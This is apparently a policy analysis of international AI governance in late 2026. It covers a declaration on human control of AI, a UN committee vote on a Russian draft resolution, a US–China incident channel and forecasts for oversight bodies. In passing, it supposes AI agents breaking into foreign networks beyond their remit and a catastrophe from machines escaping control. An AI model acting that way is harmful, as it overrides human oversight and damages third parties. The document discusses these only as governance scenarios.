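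### The declaration on human control

The call of 21 September, led by Finland with Norway's help, is the clearest statement by governments that want more. In it, they declare that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", as quoted by Mills.

The 22 names on the published list of signatories represent 20 states and the European Commission, although The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reports 21 countries and Mills reports 22.

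Mills writes that the declaration raised the possibility of an oversight body modelled on the IAEA. That makes the proposal sound firmer than it is, because the signatories only asked UN members to explore creating an institution. They made a more definite commitment on testing, which they want to be mandatory before deployment. A government could require this testing at home without waiting for an institution, and if several signatories did so in 2027, that would be a good sign that they are serious.

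The United States, China and the United Kingdom were all missing. Britain's absence is the most surprising, since Miliband's speech two days later was similar in tone to the declaration. Perhaps the British government wanted to avoid committing itself before the G20, where it will need the United States and China to take part.

### The vote in the Second Committee

Two months later the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The UN dated its press release 25 November, but the vote took place on 24 November in New York, since Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, was online before midnight there. (It gives 42 abstentions, as other Russian outlets do. The figure of 47 comes from the UN.)

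Russia introduced the draft, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Its 13 paragraphs leave out military uses. According to Коммерсантъ and the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ*, 2026), the draft supports the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue, affirms that the UN should coordinate the worldwide discussion of AI, and calls for technology transfer, "digital sovereignty" and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. Neither outlet describes a paragraph that would let anyone inspect or stop a model.

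EconoTimes sets out the opponents' reasons. The United States said the text favoured particular technologies over others, presumably open-source ones. Russia's negotiator conceded that other delegations had complained about this and said he had removed the worst passages. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that the draft went back on something governments had already agreed and tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had properly begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the text lacked consensus.

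The 79 to 57 vote on the Russian draft in November is a poor measure of support for oversight. Norway helped to lead the September declaration and then voted against the draft. Russia wrote the draft and wants controls on AI to stay national. Many of the governments that voted no had supported the appointment of the scientific panel in February. In 2025 the Second Committee approved a text on information technology by 174 votes to 2, with Argentina and the United States against, according to United Nations records. The Western governments that split from the majority in November disliked this text, and probably its sponsor, rather than UN work on technology in general.

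The American vote is not very informative on its own. In the same sitting, the United States voted against a text on sand and dust storms because it mentioned meetings in Tehran. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026) reports that the United States had opposed several other development texts on 24 November.

The vote is more useful as a guide to what developing countries want in return for their support. Cuba asked for a real role in creating AI as well as in setting the rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the next Global Dialogue. Mexico voted yes but warned the sponsors to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. When the Assembly chose the panel in February, Uruguay spoke for China and the Group of 77, a large group of developing countries, and called for frameworks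 that guarantee their "fair inclusion", according to the United Nations.

A text that offered access to the technology and also protected independent review could in principle win far more votes. If it kept the 79 supporters and won over every opponent except the United States and Paraguay, which had also voted against the panel, it would have 134 votes, more than two thirds of all UN members and enough to pass a budget. Some of the 79 would certainly drop out if the review had real power. But a possible coalition of that size shows that the Assembly divided in November partly because of how the text was drafted.

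The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December and seems not to have voted by 5 December. Its result seldom differs much from the committee's, because every member state can vote in both.

### The deal between Washington and Beijing

The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese arrangement of autumn 2026 as "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" and treats it as separate from the UN's work. The deal coincided with President Xi's state visit to Washington, which began as the Council met. A channel of this kind can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing could easily take it for an attack, and a quick admission from Washington might stop Beijing from retaliating.

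Earlier agreements between rivals suggest that such channels work best when the people who use them have a practical job to do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should signal and keep their distance at sea, and that naval officers from both sides would meet every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement survived periods of high Cold War tension. Channels between the United States and China have a poorer record. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined.

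The arrangement does not require the two governments that exchange warnings to tell other countries, such as France or Kenya, even if the agent is already in those countries' networks. A third country would benefit only if the two agreed to pass on their warnings, or if their definition of an incident became the one everybody used.

Britain's G20 presidency could be a chance to widen the deal, because both governments are members and the group has no treaty that members might fear. Its leaders agreed to create the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the banking crisis. The board's standards are not binding, but regulators adopted many of them. However, the G20 also decides by consensus. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same with AI standards, but standards without American support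 would not cover most of the frontier companies.

### What the public wants

Polls show broad support for regulating AI but give little evidence of what people think about a UN body. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Seventy per cent said AI needed regulation, and about three quarters wanted international laws to play a part.

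These surveys came before the break-ins of summer 2026, which may have increased concern. Their questions also left out the drawbacks of regulation. People who want international laws on AI may still object when foreign governments use those laws to switch off a model they rely on at work. Pew found in 2025 that across 25 countries, a median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. So an American or Chinese official heading an inspectorate would probably start at a disadvantage.

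### What could exist by the end of 2028

What can be agreed depends a good deal on the political calendar. Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029, so anything that needs American consent before then needs his. A treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate if all 100 senators voted. Macron, the most active supporter among the leaders of the permanent members, leaves office in May 2027. The new Secretary-General takes over in January 2027, and the Assembly can reconsider the scientific panel's mandate from September 2027.

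The percentages in the table are rough judgements, and a reasonable person could move the middle two by 15 points either way.

| Outcome by the end of 2028 | Chance | Who must agree | Event that would change the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporting and review body with voluntary access to companies | 65% | A majority in the Assembly, or two thirds for regular funding | The panel loses its mandate or its donors |
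| A shared incident system that includes the United States and China | 35% | Both governments, and the states that join them | A serious cross-border incident, or a breakdown between the two |
| A certification club that controls market access | 20% | The EU and several other large economies | A trade deal in which the EU weakens its AI law |
| A universal regulator with binding powers and no veto | Under 1% | The United States, China and nearly everyone else | A disaster that both governments blame on loss of control |

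**A reporting and review body** is a likely outcome because half of it already exists. The scientific panel publishes reviews that no government has to approve. The panel would need permanent staff, a standard form on which companies and governments report, and an arrangement for outside evaluators to share their results with it. The Assembly could add these without American consent, and the February vote shows that a large majority will support an independent panel if the text is uncontroversial.

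Getting evidence is the harder part. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised access to evaluators they choose, and one of those evaluators could also report to the UN if the companies agreed and the American government didn't forbid it. If Washington did forbid it, the body would survive but would go back to reading public documents. The body could also fail for lack of money, since one funded by donations from three governments and a foundation can lose a large part of its budget in one bad year. The rating would rise to perhaps 80 per cent if the Assembly gave the panel a regular budget in 2027.

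**A shared incident system.** This would require more than the existing bilateral deal. At least 20 governments, including the United States and China, would have to use a common definition of a serious incident and warn each other within about a day. Members would not have to accept any judgement about their companies, so this is one of the few multilateral arrangements that fit what Kratsios said he could tolerate. Defenders also need the system. According to EconoTimes, a Microsoft executive told the Council in November that the median time from the discovery of a security weakness to a working attack is now under 24 hours. National computer emergency teams already exchange such warnings across borders, mostly without treaties, and could handle many AI incidents through their existing contacts.

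However, a report of an AI incident can reveal what a company's best model can do, and each government will suspect the other of withholding information. The governments might also agree on a system that covers only attacks by criminals, which would leave out accidents like the one at Hugging Face.

A disaster can bring governments to agreement quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days. By 26 September governments had negotiated a convention that requires states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. The Soviet Union signed it, and it took effect a month later. An AI accident that crossed borders and killed people might well lift the chance of a shared system above 70 per cent. The nuclear convention has not guaranteed candour, however. In the autumn of 2017 monitoring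 stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that almost certainly came from southern Russia, and Russia has never admitted to a release.

The European Union could start a certification club with market access under its existing law. To count as a club, it would have to agree with at least three other large economies to allow the sale of any model tested in one of them and to bar frontier models that none of them has tested. With Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea, the members would account for slightly more than a quarter of the world's economic output. Few AI companies would give up that market, and neither the United States nor China could veto the arrangement.

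The rating is low mainly because of the timetable. Regulators are slow to trust each other's tests, even when their countries are allies. The EU and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but the arrangement did not cover every EU country until 2019. Tests of frontier models are far less settled than the rules for those factories. The second problem is the risk of American retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and Japan and South Korea also depend on American troops. Britain would be the most useful partner, because its AI Security Institute has the testers that the Commission lacks. If the British government joined the EU in recognising tests during 2027, the chance would rise to about 40 per cent. If the EU softened its law in exchange for lower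 tariffs, the chance would fall close to zero.

Governments' positions in late 2026 do not point towards a universal regulator that could bind every country and that no country could block. The United States rejects such a body outright, Russia insists on consensus and national control, and China's idea of UN governance does not include a body that could overrule it on its own laboratories. Even the governments that signed the September declaration asked only to explore a much smaller step.

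If the politics improved, there would still be too little time to complete the project. Even the Montreal Protocol took 16 months from signature to entry into force. An AI treaty would have to be ready for signature by about the middle of 2027, and nobody has begun to negotiate one. Only a catastrophe that American and Chinese leaders both blamed on machines escaping control could speed this up enough. If each suspected the other of sabotage, the same event would make an agreement harder. Even if both governments were frightened, they would probably first seek a pact between themselves that gave each a veto.
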